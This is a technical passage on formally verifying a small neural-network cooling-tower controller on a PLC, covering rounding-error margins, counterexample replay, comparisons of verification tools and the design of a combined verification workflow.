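This is a simplified form of Murray's calculation, which measures the errors of a whole layer together. ReLU cannot enlarge an error, so it adds nothing. The starting error δ_0 is zero if the verifier covers every real-valued temperature in the range, because the rounded reading is then one of them.

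The weights determine how fast the bound grows. With S = 100 in every layer, the cooling-tower network would have these bounds:

| A in each layer | After the first hidden layer | After the fourth hidden layer | At the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 0.0046 | 0.018 |

These values are illustrative, and an engineer would calculate A and S from the real weights and input ranges. For a fan speed between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.0017 is less than a fifth of a percentage point, which is easy to accept, but a bound of 0.018 is 1.8 percentage points, which could matter.

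The margin has to make the property harder to satisfy in two places. Let v be the exact speed, a the exact score for ventilation and b the higher of the other two scores. Let δ_v and δ_s be the error bounds for the speed and the scores. The PLC may select ventilation when its exact score is up to 2δ_s below b, because rounding could raise one score and lower the other. The verifier should therefore look for an input that satisfies

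a ≥ b − 2δ_s and (v < 0.6 + δ_v or v > 1 − δ_v).

If no such input exists, the fan-speed constraint holds on the PLC. With δ_v = 0.0017, the exact network must keep the speed at 60.17 per cent or more. If the PLC compares softmax shares, δ_s must also cover rounding in the softmax.

The upper limit can be a problem if the fan is supposed to reach full speed, since the exact network then exceeds 1 − δ_v. The simplest solution is to cap the speed at 1 in the PLC program after the network. The cap guarantees the upper limit, so the verifier only has to prove the lower one.

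A margin doesn't help prove a property that the network only just satisfies. The two-neuron network reaches y = 1 at x = 1, so no tool can prove y ≤ 1 − δ. The original property, y ≤ 1, still holds on the PLC because one of the two terms is always zero and the addition is exact. Monotonicity has a similar problem. Close to the border between two modes, the winning mode's lead is smaller than any fixed margin. For such properties, the engineer needs exhaustive testing or a model checker that reproduces the PLC's arithmetic.

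When the worst-case bound is too large, a measurement can reduce it. Murray runs the same network in 64-bit arithmetic, where the rounding bound is about 500 million times smaller, and compares the results for a given input. The measured difference plus the 64-bit bound is a rigorous error bound for that input. Extending this bound to surrounding inputs also requires a limit on how large the network's internal values can become there.

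This matters most when the margin is large compared with the network's lead. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Murray's method guaranteed the class of 46.1 per cent of the images under exact arithmetic, but only 18.9 per cent with the worst-case rounding margin. Measurements raised the share to 33.0 per cent. On handwritten digits, the worst-case margin reduced the share only from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent. For the cooling tower, an engineer could take the measurement at all 273,921 inputs, but checking the property directly at each one would be simpler.

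The verifier's own calculations also contain rounding errors. PyRAT's developers state that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. According to Murray, PyRAT does this by rounding its intervals outwards, which protects the proof from PyRAT's rounding errors. The engineer still has to show that the proof covers the PLC's precision and order of operations.

### Replaying a counterexample

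Lopez-Miguel and colleagues replayed counterexamples in S7-PLCSIM Advanced, Siemens's PLC simulator. They forced the three temperatures to the values in each counterexample, ran the original PLC code and checked the fan speed and the modes.

Their account leaves some doubt about which tool's counterexamples they replayed. According to the text, the counterexamples came from PLCverif, but the caption-like description of the fan-speed example attributes its counterexample to nnenum, which, by their own results, could not check that property. This matters because PLCverif works on the PLC code with the PLC's number types, so a successful replay of its counterexample is weak evidence that one from nnenum would also reproduce.

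An engineer can replay a counterexample as follows:

1. Convert the input to the type that the PLC receives. For the cooling tower, 23.6 degrees becomes the integer 236.
2. If the verifier returned a value between two permitted readings, such as 23.64, try the readings on either side. With three temperatures, this can give up to eight combinations.
3. Set the simulator to the same PLC model and firmware as the real controller, and load the compiled program that will run there.
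4. Set any stored values, force the inputs and run a complete cycle. For a property about two cycles, run both in order.
5. Check the outputs against the requirement in words, as well as against the formula.
6. Compare the outputs with those that the verifier's copy of the network gives for the same input.

Step 5 can expose a badly written formula, and step 6 a faulty translation. The result then falls into one of these classes:

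| Replay result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The PLC violates the requirement | A real fault | Retrain the network or change the program |
| The PLC violates the formula but meets the requirement in words | A mistake in the formula | Correct it and repeat the verification |
| The PLC meets the formula, and the outputs agree within the rounding margin | A borderline case | Treat the property as unproved and examine nearby inputs |
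| The PLC meets the formula, but the outputs differ by more than the margin | A translation error | Compare the two versions layer by layer |
| The PLC cannot receive the input, and all neighbouring readings pass | A violation between permitted readings | Restrict the query to permitted readings, or test them exhaustively |

The borderline case deserves attention even though the PLC passed, because a different compiler or a small change to the program could alter the rounding and cause a violation. The last case could also become a real fault if someone later installed a sensor with finer resolution.

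Replay can reveal a false alarm but not a false proof. To support a proof, the engineer can run the PLC program and the translated network on the same large set of inputs. If any outputs differ by more than the rounding margin, the translation must contain an error.

### How the verification competition judges counterexamples

The organisers of VNN-COMP face the same problem with thousands of results. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the constraints within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this effectively relaxed the property, so one tool could correctly prove the original while another received credit for a counterexample to the relaxed version.

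Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU and use the resulting outputs instead of the tool's own. If these outputs satisfy the constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that reported a proof. If they miss by at most 10^-4, the tool still receives full points, but its answer does not count against other tools.

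An engineer can adopt most of this procedure. Exact inputs matter just as much on a PLC, and the fixed runtime should be the PLC simulator. A tolerance of 10^-4 is about twice the rounding bound for a single neuron with S = 100, but far below the bound of 0.018 in the example with larger weights, so the margin calculated for the particular controller is a better threshold for calling a result borderline. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results, though reproducible under their rule, still depend on the software that runs the network.

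The available evidence suggests that counterexamples usually still work after translation. Manino and colleagues converted competition networks to C and reran the known counterexamples in 32-bit arithmetic. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of the 208 false properties, including all 193 for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The two exceptions, which had five and six recorded counterexamples, were among the 15 false properties of networks that estimate probability densities.

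A failure rate of about one per cent is reassuring for controllers, but it doesn't show how many proofs survive translation.

### Tools that reduce the translation work

Several tools can replace manual steps in CERN's process. Onnx2c turns an ONNX network into a self-contained C program, and keras2c does the same for a Keras network such as CERN's. To make a complete program for CBMC or another software verifier, Manino and colleagues added a short main function to the generated code. This function restricts the inputs and checks the outputs according to the original VNN-LIB property.

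The C code specifies the order of the additions, which ONNX leaves open, but the PLC may use a different order. If the C program starts each sum with the bias and the PLC adds the bias last, the two can round differently. A bit-precise proof about the C code would then not apply exactly to the PLC program.

VNN-LIB 2.0 comes with property-file parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml, so developers no longer have to write their own. A shared parser helps different tools read a file the same way, but it cannot detect a missing negation or a temperature in the wrong units.

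CAISAR, a platform for checking the safety and robustness of AI software, can read .nnet files, which could make converting them to ONNX unnecessary. Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, addresses the scaling problem by letting an engineer write the requirement in physical units, such as degrees, and state separately how those units relate to the network's inputs.

Other products work in the opposite direction, bringing a network or an algorithm to the PLC. MathWorks' *Simulink PLC Coder* generates Structured Text from Simulink models and MATLAB functions, including for Siemens's programming environment, along with test benches for checking the generated code in the programming environment. An engineer with an ONNX file would first have to express the network as a suitable model or function. Researchers have also written a library in the standard PLC languages that runs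 neural networks on the PLC.

A PLC can also run the ONNX model directly, without conversion to PLC code. According to Beckhoff's *Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX)*, both inference engines in the company's TwinCAT control software accept this format. The engineer can then give the same file to the verifier and the controller. However, the network's calculations run in the engine instead of the PLC program, so a tool such as PLCverif cannot examine them.

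### What remains to be trusted

Each route leaves a different link for the engineer to check:

| Route | What the proof covers | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy weights from the PLC code to ONNX, as CERN did | A copy of the deployed weights | The copying, the converter and the rounding margin |
| Generate PLC code from ONNX | The original network | The generator, later edits to the PLC code and the rounding margin |
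| Load ONNX directly on the controller | The file that the controller uses | The inference engine's calculations and the rounding margin |
| Convert ONNX to C and use a model checker | The generated C code | The converter and any difference between C and PLC arithmetic |

All four also depend on the verifier, the PLC's firmware and any compiler involved.

CERN's route starts from the weights in the PLC program, so it can include a mistake made when transferring the network to the PLC. A verifier that receives the network straight from Keras would analyse the correct weights and miss the mistake.

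The engineer can check the weights without trusting any converter. The cooling-tower network has only 284 weights and biases, so a short script can extract them from the PLC program and the ONNX file and compare their 32-bit values one by one. This catches lost digits and transposed tables if the script matches each number to its position in the network. It doesn't catch a wrong loop limit or a missing ReLU, so the engineer also needs to compare the outputs.

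Both checks apply only to the specific files checked, so the engineer should record the exact versions of the PLC program, the ONNX file and the property, and repeat the checks whenever any of them changes.

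## How the methods compare on the criteria

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues ran PLCverif, Z3 and nnenum on the same desktop computer, with an AMD Ryzen 7 2700X processor at 4 GHz, 48 GB of memory and Ubuntu 20.04. They used CBMC 5.10, Z3 4.12.1 through its Python interface, and nnenum at commit cf7c0e7.

### CERN's times

The table gives running times in seconds. The first two properties consist of several queries, so their rows give the mean and standard deviation.

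| Property | Queries | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode reachability | 3 | 4,932 ± 5,908 | 454 ± 88 | Under 1 | Yes |
| Fan-speed reachability | 4 | 6,162 ± 5,909 | 1,741 ± 1,588 | Under 1 | Yes |
| Fan-speed constraint | 1 | 2,469 | 1,049 | Not possible | Yes |
| Monotonicity | 1 | 144 | 727 | Under 1 | Yes |
| Softmax overflow | 1 | 11 | Not possible | Not possible | No |
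| Robustness | 1 | 3,517 | 2,820 | Not possible | Yes |

Multiplying each mean time by the number of queries gives the total time. PLCverif took 45,585 seconds, or about 12.7 hours, for all 11 queries. Z3 took 12,922 seconds, or about 3.6 hours, for the ten it could express. Nnenum took less than a second for each of its eight queries. Exhaustive testing checked every property in a single run of 288 seconds.

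On the eight queries that all three tools could handle, PLCverif took 11 hours, Z3 took 2.5 hours and nnenum took less than eight seconds. However, PLCverif refuted monotonicity about five times as fast as Z3 did.

### Why the times are not directly comparable

The model checker PLCverif and exhaustive testing covered the same 273,921 combinations of readings, because the PLC program receives readings in whole tenths of a degree. PLCverif took about 160 times as long, but it analysed the PLC program with the program's own number types, whereas the tests ran in Python. An engineer might get much of that benefit more quickly from the C files that CBMC analysed, which are in the study's published code, *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program*. The engineer could replace the arbitrary inputs in those files with three nested loops, compile them and run every combination,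 probably in seconds.

Nnenum searched a continuous box, which also contains all the temperatures between the readings. Its proofs therefore cover more inputs than PLCverif's, but its counterexamples may not occur on the PLC.

The tools also worked on problems of different sizes. Nnenum analysed half of the network at a time, without the softmax. The only CBMC command in the paper unrolls two PLC cycles, so PLCverif may have analysed two passes through the network even when one was enough.

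Query times vary so much that the means are poor predictors of how long a single query will take. For mode reachability, PLCverif's standard deviation is larger than its mean. Two queries of 25 minutes and one of 3.3 hours would give that mean and standard deviation. An engineer planning a fourth such query could not tell whether to wait for it or leave it running overnight.

Nearly all the times in the table are for finding counterexamples, so they show almost nothing about how long a proof takes. The four fan-speed queries share a single "yes", so one of them could have been a proof that the network never reaches a certain range, which might explain part of the spread in times. PLCverif's 11 seconds for softmax overflow came from an assertion that could miss the fault.

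Ladner and colleagues measured each verifier's start-up time in the 2026 competition by running it on trivial networks. Nnenum took 0.9 seconds, α,β-CROWN 5.6 and PyRAT 7.5. Start-up may therefore account for most of the time that nnenum, the fastest tool, took at CERN. On a network this small, another verifier could take several seconds longer only because it starts more slowly.

### CERN's ratings

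Lopez-Miguel and colleagues summarised their experience in a second table:

| Criterion | PLCverif | nnenum | Z3 | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Low | Very high | Medium | High, for this example |
| Scalability | Low | High | Medium | Very low |
| Expressiveness | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Same number types as the PLC | Yes | No | No | No |
| Plug-and-play | Yes | No | No | No |

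Z3 and nnenum have the same rating for expressiveness, but the paper's text ranks Z3 higher. The results support the text, because Z3 could check five of the six properties and nnenum only three. "Medium" would suit Z3 better. Testing received "medium" although it covered all six.

The paper credits nnenum with a fan-speed counterexample, yet marks that property as impossible for it. This may be a mistake. Alternatively, nnenum may have found an input with a speed below 60 per cent while checking fan-speed reachability, and the full network may select ventilation for that input. In that case, nnenum would have found a real violation by chance.

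The scalability ratings are the researchers' judgement, since they tested only one network. The ratings also don't distinguish between scaling to larger networks and scaling to more input values.

### How CERN's 2025 review differs

In their 2025 review, Fink and colleagues rate six families of methods, based on the literature and CERN's experience. The table replaces their symbols with words, from "very good" for the highest scalability rating to "very poor" for the lowest.

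| Family | Can prove a property | Can find a counterexample | Scalability | Handles feedback from the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set propagation | Sometimes | Yes | Good | No |
| Optimisation, including SMT | Yes | Yes | Poor | No |
| Search | No | Yes | Very good | No |
| Set propagation over k steps | Sometimes | Yes | Moderate | Yes, usually for a limited number of steps |
| Lyapunov and barrier functions | Sometimes | Yes | Moderate | Yes |
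| Model checking | Yes | Yes | Very poor | Yes |

Both CERN publications find that model checking can handle the widest range of properties but scales badly. Their scalability ratings for testing differ because exhaustive testing, rated lowest in 2023, has to try every input, whereas search, rated highest in 2025, can stop at the first counterexample.

Nnenum has no clear place in the 2025 table. The set-propagation row describes incomplete methods, but nnenum is complete because it splits sets as well as propagating them. Other tools that combine methods have no row either, although Fink and colleagues say in the text that such tools have verified networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs. An engineer who looked only at the table would underestimate current network verifiers.

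The categories differ because the publications address different problems. In 2023 the team wanted to check a particular PLC program, so it mattered whether a tool could read that program and reproduce its arithmetic. The 2025 review also covers the controlled plant, so it separates methods that can handle feedback from those that can't. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between VNN-COMP and ARCH-COMP. The 2025 table has no columns for number types or plug-and-play, but the review mentions that checking the final code can expose bugs introduced by translation.

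### Whether one verifier is best at everything

CERN's comparison included only one network verifier. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared eight on 79 image classifiers, 41 for handwritten digits from MNIST and 38 for objects in CIFAR-10 photographs. For each network, they took 100 images and checked whether small changes to the pixels could alter the classification. Each query had a limit of 3,600 seconds, and each CPU tool had one processor core and 3 GB of memory. They kept the default settings, as a typical user would.

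The main results are for ReLU networks without pooling layers, with 2,500 queries for each image collection:

| Verifier | Runs on | Solved, MNIST | Solved, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| At least one CPU tool | | 1,913 | 972 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
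| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| At least one GPU tool | | 2,308 | 2,364 |

No verifier was best on both collections. Nnenum did almost as well as VeriNet on MNIST but came last on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, 1,400 of its failures were errors, many related to the network's structure, and the other 1,024 came from running out of memory. On MNIST, its main problem was running out of memory, and allowing it more memory mostly turned those failures into timeouts.

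König and colleagues also measured how much each tool adds to a group that runs together. If s(V) is the number of queries that at least one tool in group V solves, the marginal contribution of tool v is

s(V) − s(V without v).

Suppose tools A and B solve the same 90 queries and tool C solves ten others. A and B each have a marginal contribution of zero, because either can replace the other, while C's is ten. The Shapley value corrects for this by averaging a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the group, which gives A and B 45 each and C ten. β-CROWN solved the most MNIST queries, but its marginal contribution rounded to zero because the other GPU tools together solved nearly all of the same queries. Its share of the Shapley values, however, was 42 per cent, the highest of the three.

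König and colleagues' counts suggest that choosing the right tool matters more than running several, although they conclude that the tools complement one another strongly. On each image collection, the best CPU tool solved 94 per cent of the queries that at least one CPU tool solved, and the best GPU tool solved 97 to 99 per cent of those that at least one GPU tool solved. Running VeriNet and nnenum in parallel on MNIST, with half the time each, raised the number solved only from 1,799 to 1,817. But the best tool differed between collections, so an engineer can't safely choose one from results on other people's networks.

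GPU tools remained competitive after König and colleagues adjusted for cost. A GPU machine cost about 47 times as much per hour in the cloud as a comparable CPU machine, so they cut the GPU tools' time limit to about 77 seconds. β-CROWN still solved 2,245 of the MNIST queries, only two fewer than with the original limit. CPU tools did better on some other networks. On MNIST networks with tanh activations, the CPU tool VeriNet solved 556 of 600 queries, while β-CROWN solved 319.

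By contrast, when König and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 competition results, β-CROWN was ahead of the other GPU tools almost everywhere. They attribute the difference mainly to the competition's smaller and less varied set of networks, and note that competitors adapt their tools to the benchmarks in advance. With settings chosen by experts, α,β-CROWN came close to dominating the 2026 competition, scoring 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track and all 600 in the extended track.

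The question may matter little in practice for a controller like the cooling tower's, because three verifiers solved every ACAS Xu query in 2026 and those networks are much larger. Compatibility is a more likely obstacle. In the 2024 study, four of the five CPU tools each had 1,400 errors on CIFAR-10 from unsupported structures or unknown causes, so CERN's trouble with VeriNet and α,β-CROWN was not unusual.

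### An updated comparison

The updated ratings below are for a small ReLU controller with a few coarse inputs and the tools available in 2026. They are based on the CERN study, the later competitions and the software-verifier results of Manino and colleagues.

| Criterion | Method | 2023 | Updated | Reason | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Model checking | Low | Low | The solver models every rounded operation bit by bit | Short integers in place of floating-point numbers |
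| | Network verifier | Very high | Very high | Several tools prove properties of larger controllers in seconds | Many inputs and wide ranges |
| | SMT solver (Z3) | Medium | Medium | CERN's queries took minutes to tens of minutes | Narrower input ranges, or a floating-point encoding, which is slower |
| | Exhaustive testing | High | High | One 288-second run covered every property | A finer grid or more inputs |
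| Scalability | Model checking | Low | Low | Most software verifiers solve only very small networks | A property that holds whatever the network outputs |
| | Network verifier | High | High | Tight bounds avoid most splits | Many ReLUs that can be either active or inactive |
| | SMT solver (Z3) | Medium | Low | Without bounds, the search finds contradictions late | A solver built for networks, such as NeuralSAT |
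| | Exhaustive testing | Very low | High for neurons, very low for inputs | Each input combination needs one pass through the network | Rounding the inputs to a coarser grid |
| Expressiveness | Model checking | High | High | The query can include timers, stored values and several cycles | A requirement on the plant, unless the program includes a plant model |
| | Network verifier | Low | Medium | VNN-LIB 2.0 can relate several outputs and runs | A tool that reads only VNN-LIB 1.0 |
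| | SMT solver (Z3) | Low | Medium | Formulas can combine the network with other logic | Exponentials, unless a condition on the scores can replace them |
| | Exhaustive testing | Medium | High | A script can check any condition on the stored outputs | Stored values that create too many combinations |
| Type match | Model checking | Yes | Yes | The model keeps the program's number formats | Library functions that differ from the PLC's |
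| | Network verifier | No | No | Many tools assume real arithmetic, and ONNX leaves the order of additions open | A safety margin larger than the rounding error |
| | SMT solver (Z3) | No | No | The usual encoding uses real numbers | A floating-point encoding in the PLC's order of operations |
| | Exhaustive testing | No | Depends on the set-up | CERN tested in Python | Tests on the PLC or an exact simulator |
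| Plug-and-play | Model checking | Yes | Yes | PLCverif reads the PLC program | A network that runs outside the PLC program |
| | Network verifier | No | No | The tool needs an ONNX copy | A controller that loads the same ONNX file |
| | SMT solver (Z3) | No | No | An engineer has to write the encoding | A tested script that reads the weights from the PLC program |
| | Exhaustive testing | No | Depends on the set-up | CERN used a separate test program | Tests that drive the original program in a simulator |

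Exhaustive testing comes out better than in 2023 because several of its weaknesses belonged to CERN's set-up.

### Running a fair comparison on another network

An engineer who repeats the comparison should give every tool the same input domain and the same formula for each property. If a tool can only search a continuous box, the engineer should report separately any violations that occur only between permitted readings. If a tool can't express a property, the engineer should record the result as "not expressible", because substituting a simpler property would make the tool look faster than it is.

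The queries should include both true and false properties, which are easy to write for a controller with few inputs by using a table of all its outputs. If the highest fan speed in the table is 0.97, "the speed never exceeds 0.96" is false, while "the speed never exceeds 0.98" is true for every permitted reading and probably between readings too. Running both shows how long a tool takes to refute a property and to prove one. The table also gives the correct answers for the permitted readings.

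The time limit can change how the methods rank, so it should be fixed before the first run. Under the 116-second limit that VNN-COMP set for ACAS Xu, PLCverif would have finished one of CERN's four single-query properties (softmax overflow), and Z3 would have finished none of the three it could express. With an hour, PLCverif would have finished all four and Z3 all three.

Timeouts need their own column because they can distort average solving times. Suppose a tool solves nine queries in ten seconds each and times out on the tenth. If the timeout counts as the full limit, the average time is 69 seconds with a ten-minute limit and 369 seconds with a one-hour limit, even though the tool solved the same nine queries. If the average excludes the timeout, it is ten seconds and hides the failure. Listing the result and time for each query avoids both problems.

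Each tool should run with the same memory and number of processor cores, or on machines of equal cost if some tools need a GPU. Subtracting start-up time, measured on a trivial network, makes short runs comparable. Running the tools with default settings shows what a new user can expect. If the engineer tunes one tool, they should tune the others by the same amount.

Wrong answers should be penalized far more heavily than missing ones. Under the VNN-COMP rules, one incorrect result cancels 15 correct ones. That is lenient for a safety case, where a single false proof is reason enough to stop using the tool until its developers have found the cause. A counterexample that fails on replay is less serious, but it should still be counted as a wrong answer.

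The comparison should include engineering hours as well as running times. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues don't report how long it took to copy the weights for nnenum or write the Z3 encoding, so we can't tell which method needed the least work overall. PLCverif's 12.7 hours could run overnight unsupervised, while translating a network takes an engineer's attention. The record should also separate the initial set-up from the work that recurs whenever the network changes. A conversion script that takes 16 hours to write and saves one hour per version recovers the time spent writing it only after 16 versions.

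## Choosing and running a combined workflow

Each method works well for some properties of a controller and badly for others, so most projects need several. The order in which the engineer uses them affects the running time and which kinds of fault can go undetected.

### Two orders of work

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend starting with the code, verifying as much as possible with PLCverif, and switching to a network verifier when model checking becomes too slow. Finally, they recommend checking the results in a simulator, because the network verifier's number types differ from the PLC's.

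Many network verifiers search for failures first and attempt a proof only if they find none. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs. If none violates the property, it computes a rough enclosure of the possible outputs, then a tighter one, and finally tries exact analysis where possible. An engineer can organise a whole project in the same way, by searching for failures first, then using a network verifier to prove the properties for which none were found, and keeping the model checker for properties that depend on the deployed code.

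Judging by CERN's own times, searching for counterexamples first would have been faster. PLCverif took 12.7 hours, but the 288-second exhaustive test could have settled the five properties that had counterexamples before PLCverif started. PLCverif would then have needed only 11 seconds to check for softmax overflow, and the whole job would have taken about five minutes. The engineer would save the same time with every retrained network.

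This example flatters the search, because almost every property failed. In general, suppose a search takes s seconds and has a probability q of finding a violation, and the proof tool would otherwise take P seconds. Searching first saves time on average when

q · P > s.

PLCverif needed 2,469 seconds for the fan-speed constraint, so running a one-minute search first would save time on average if it had more than a 2.4 per cent chance of finding a counterexample. SuperSimple's gradient search refuted 30 per cent of the queries in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026. A search should find faults less often in a mature controller, but 2.4 per cent is a low threshold. If the verifier finishes in a second, searching first saves almost no time.

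The two orders also miss different faults. In CERN's order, the properties hardest for the model checker move to a tool with different arithmetic. A wrong "holds" can survive all three steps because replay can't expose a false proof. In the search-first order, the main danger is that the engineer stops after a search that finds no counterexample. SuperSimple's search found none of the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench. A search on an ONNX copy also can't find a fault that exists only in the PLC program, such as an integer division that drops the tenths of a degree, so the engineer should run the search on the deployed program wherever that is fast enough.

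For requirements that span many cycles, it can help to rule out safe behaviour before searching for violations. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) does this for a PLC-controlled water tank and an engine controller. Both controllers are ordinary code, and a neural network models the plant. A program that can take k different paths in each cycle has k^H possible sequences over H cycles, so three modes over ten cycles give 59,049. RampoNN bounds the plant's behaviour for whole groups of sequences, discards the groups that provably meet the requirement, and searches the rest. If every sequence that starts in one of the three modes were provably safe, the method could discard a third of the sequences together. It sped up the discovery of violations by up to 98.27 per cent. The reliability of the pruning depends on the plant model and the error bound that the engineer assumes for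 it.

### Five questions for each property

The engineer can choose a method by asking these questions in order. Unless exhaustive testing is possible, a quick search is usually worth running before a slow proof.

1. Can a test cover every input? Multiply the numbers of possible values, including those of any stored variables, and then multiply by the time per test. In 12 hours, a PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle can test 4.3 million combinations, and a compiled copy that takes a microsecond per test can manage 43 billion. If the total fits, exhaustive testing settles any property of one or two runs.
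2. Does the property involve one run, two runs or time? All the methods can handle one run. For two runs, use a network verifier that reads VNN-LIB 2.0 or a model checker that unrolls two cycles. If time enters only through timers and counters, use a model checker with k-induction. If the plant's response matters, use a closed-loop tool or a certificate, together with a plant model.
3. Does the property depend on the deployed code? It does if it concerns overflow, number conversion or an interlock, or if its margin is thinner than the rounding error. These cases favour model checking. If the network is too large for that, split the guarantee as described below.
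4. Is the network piecewise linear? A ReLU network suits a complete network verifier, or Z3 if the network is small and the query includes other logic. For tanh or sigmoid, try α,β-CROWN first. If the only curved function is a softmax at the output, restate the property in terms of the scores.
5. How many inputs and neurons are there? With a handful of inputs, a tool can divide the input ranges. With hundreds, it usually has to split on ReLUs, which favours a GPU tool such as α,β-CROWN. Count the inputs that vary in the query, since those held constant add no difficulty. If no verifier finishes, the engineer is left with a search and a statistical bound.

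### Selection for the cooling-tower network

The first question is enough to choose the method for all six properties, because the PLC itself could run the network on every possible reading in about 46 minutes. If the engineer saves the speed and the three mode shares as 32-bit numbers, the results fit in a 4.4 MB file. A script can then check all six properties, and any the engineer adds later, without running the network again.

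The later questions would matter if the sensors reported hundredths of a degree, because the PLC would need 30 days to test all 261 million combinations. A compiled copy could still test them in minutes, but the engineer would have to show that the copy matches the PLC. The last column gives an alternative for each property.

| Property | With readings in tenths | If the PLC cannot test every reading |
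|---|---|---|
| Mode reachability | Find one reading in the file for each mode | Search; one example per mode is enough |
| Fan-speed reachability | Compare the speeds in the file with the ranges the designer expects | Search, then use a network verifier for ranges that should be unreachable |
| Fan-speed constraint | Check the speed in every ventilation entry | Network verifier with a rounding margin, with the speed and scores in one output array |
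| Monotonicity | Compare each ventilation entry with its three warmer neighbours | Two-run query in VNN-LIB 2.0, with extra tests on the PLC near the borders between modes |
| Softmax overflow | Check that every share lies between 0 and 1 | Network verifier to bound the scores, then a model checker for the softmax code |
| Robustness near an operating point | Compare the modes of all entries near that point | One-run query in a network verifier |

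We can't use the file to check whether the outlet water stays within its temperature limits. That requires a closed-loop tool or a certificate, based on the answer to the second question.

### Selection for a larger network

Collins Aerospace contributed a much larger case to VNN-COMP. Its three networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing or a pump, from a series of sensor readings. They have 400 to 800 inputs and 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. They are not controllers, but a plant operator could use the same kind of network to decide when to service a pump.

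The first question rules out exhaustive testing, because even if each of 400 inputs had only two possible values, there would be about 10^120 combinations to test.

The benchmark has three kinds of query. Robustness queries change between 2 and 16 readings by 5 to 40 per cent. Monotonicity queries shift readings by 5 to 20 per cent. "If-then" queries require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. The robustness and monotonicity queries start from a fixed recording for which the network's estimate is known, so, like the if-then queries, they involve only one run of the network.

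None of these properties depends on the deployed code. If they did, model checking would be infeasible. In the earlier estimate for the cooling tower, each floating-point multiplication produced about 4,000 logical conditions. Every weight takes part in at least one multiplication, so the smallest Collins network would produce about 240 million conditions and the largest about a billion.

The networks use only ReLU activations, and the robustness queries vary at most 16 inputs, so the answers to the last two questions favor a network verifier. The competition results support that choice, since seven verifiers settled all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Nnenum took at most 2.5 seconds per query, excluding start-up.

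The results also show why a search tool and a proof tool work well together. SobolBox, which only searches, found all 17 counterexamples in under six seconds each. CORA proved all 45 true properties but found none of the counterexamples. An engineer who used only CORA would have had 17 unanswered queries and no sign that those properties were violated.

### Splitting the guarantee

When the network is too large for code-level model checking, the engineer can divide the argument into three parts. Let f be the network in the ONNX file, F the network code on the PLC, X the permitted inputs and Y the acceptable outputs.

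1. Network: for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y and stays at least δ away from its limits.
2. Translation: for every x in X that the PLC can receive, F(x) differs from f(x) by at most δ.
3. Surrounding program: it passes only inputs in X to the network, and if the network's output lies in Y, the command to the equipment meets the requirement.

A network verifier handles the first part. A model checker can handle the third by replacing the network with a block that returns any value in Y. For example, the program might convert the fan speed to a whole percentage before sending it to the motor drive. The model checker then checks this conversion for every speed from 0.6 to 1, without analysing the network.

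The second part is the assumption that joins the other two, and the engineer should write it out in full. It could read, "For every permitted reading, the network code in PLC program version 7 gives a fan speed within 0.0017 of the speed from ONNX file version 7." The engineer must also write a similar statement for the mode scores.

The engineer can support this assumption by testing the code layer by layer. Before the ReLU, a layer only multiplies by constants and adds, so nine tests are enough to determine what a layer with eight inputs computes. The first test sets all eight inputs to 0 and returns the biases. Each of the others sets one input to 1 and the rest to 0, and returns the biases plus one column of weights. The cooling-tower network needs 4 tests for its first layer and 9 for each of the other four, or 40 in total. These tests would reveal a transposed table, a missing bias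 or a wrong loop limit. A few more inputs, chosen to make each neuron's sum positive once and negative once, check the ReLUs.

These tests cover all inputs only if the code performs the same operations whatever the values are. An engineer can confirm this by reading the seven lines of code for a layer. The rounding bound then limits the remaining difference. A model checker can also check each layer for overflow, which is far easier than checking the whole network.

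If the engineer can't run the layers separately, for instance because an inference engine runs the network, they can instead use equivalence tests, which compare the outputs of the PLC and the ONNX file on the same inputs. An error that affects at least 1 per cent of inputs has a 95 per cent chance of appearing within about 300 random tests. A transposed weight table would probably affect nearly every input, so it should appear at once. Random tests may miss an error confined to a rare case, so the sample should also include the ends of each range and readings close to the borders between modes.

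### Running several verifiers in parallel

A parallel portfolio starts several verifiers on the same query and accepts the first answer. Spek (2023), in *Auto-Verify*, built portfolios from four verifiers and compared them with each verifier running alone on the same machine, which had 32 processor cores and two GPUs. The verifiers in a portfolio shared the cores equally. The best single tool was α,β-CROWN on all three sets of queries:

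| Queries | α,β-CROWN alone | Portfolio, default settings | Portfolio, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 on handwritten digits | 15.3 hours, 99 unsolved | 10.3 hours, 92 unsolved | 11.1 hours, 104 unsolved |
| 3,300 on colour photographs | 46.7 hours, 482 unsolved | 42.5 hours, 430 unsolved | 73.9 hours, 808 unsolved |
| 32 from TLLVerifyBench | 1.73 hours, 10 unsolved | 1.72 hours, 10 unsolved | 1.71 hours, 10 unsolved |

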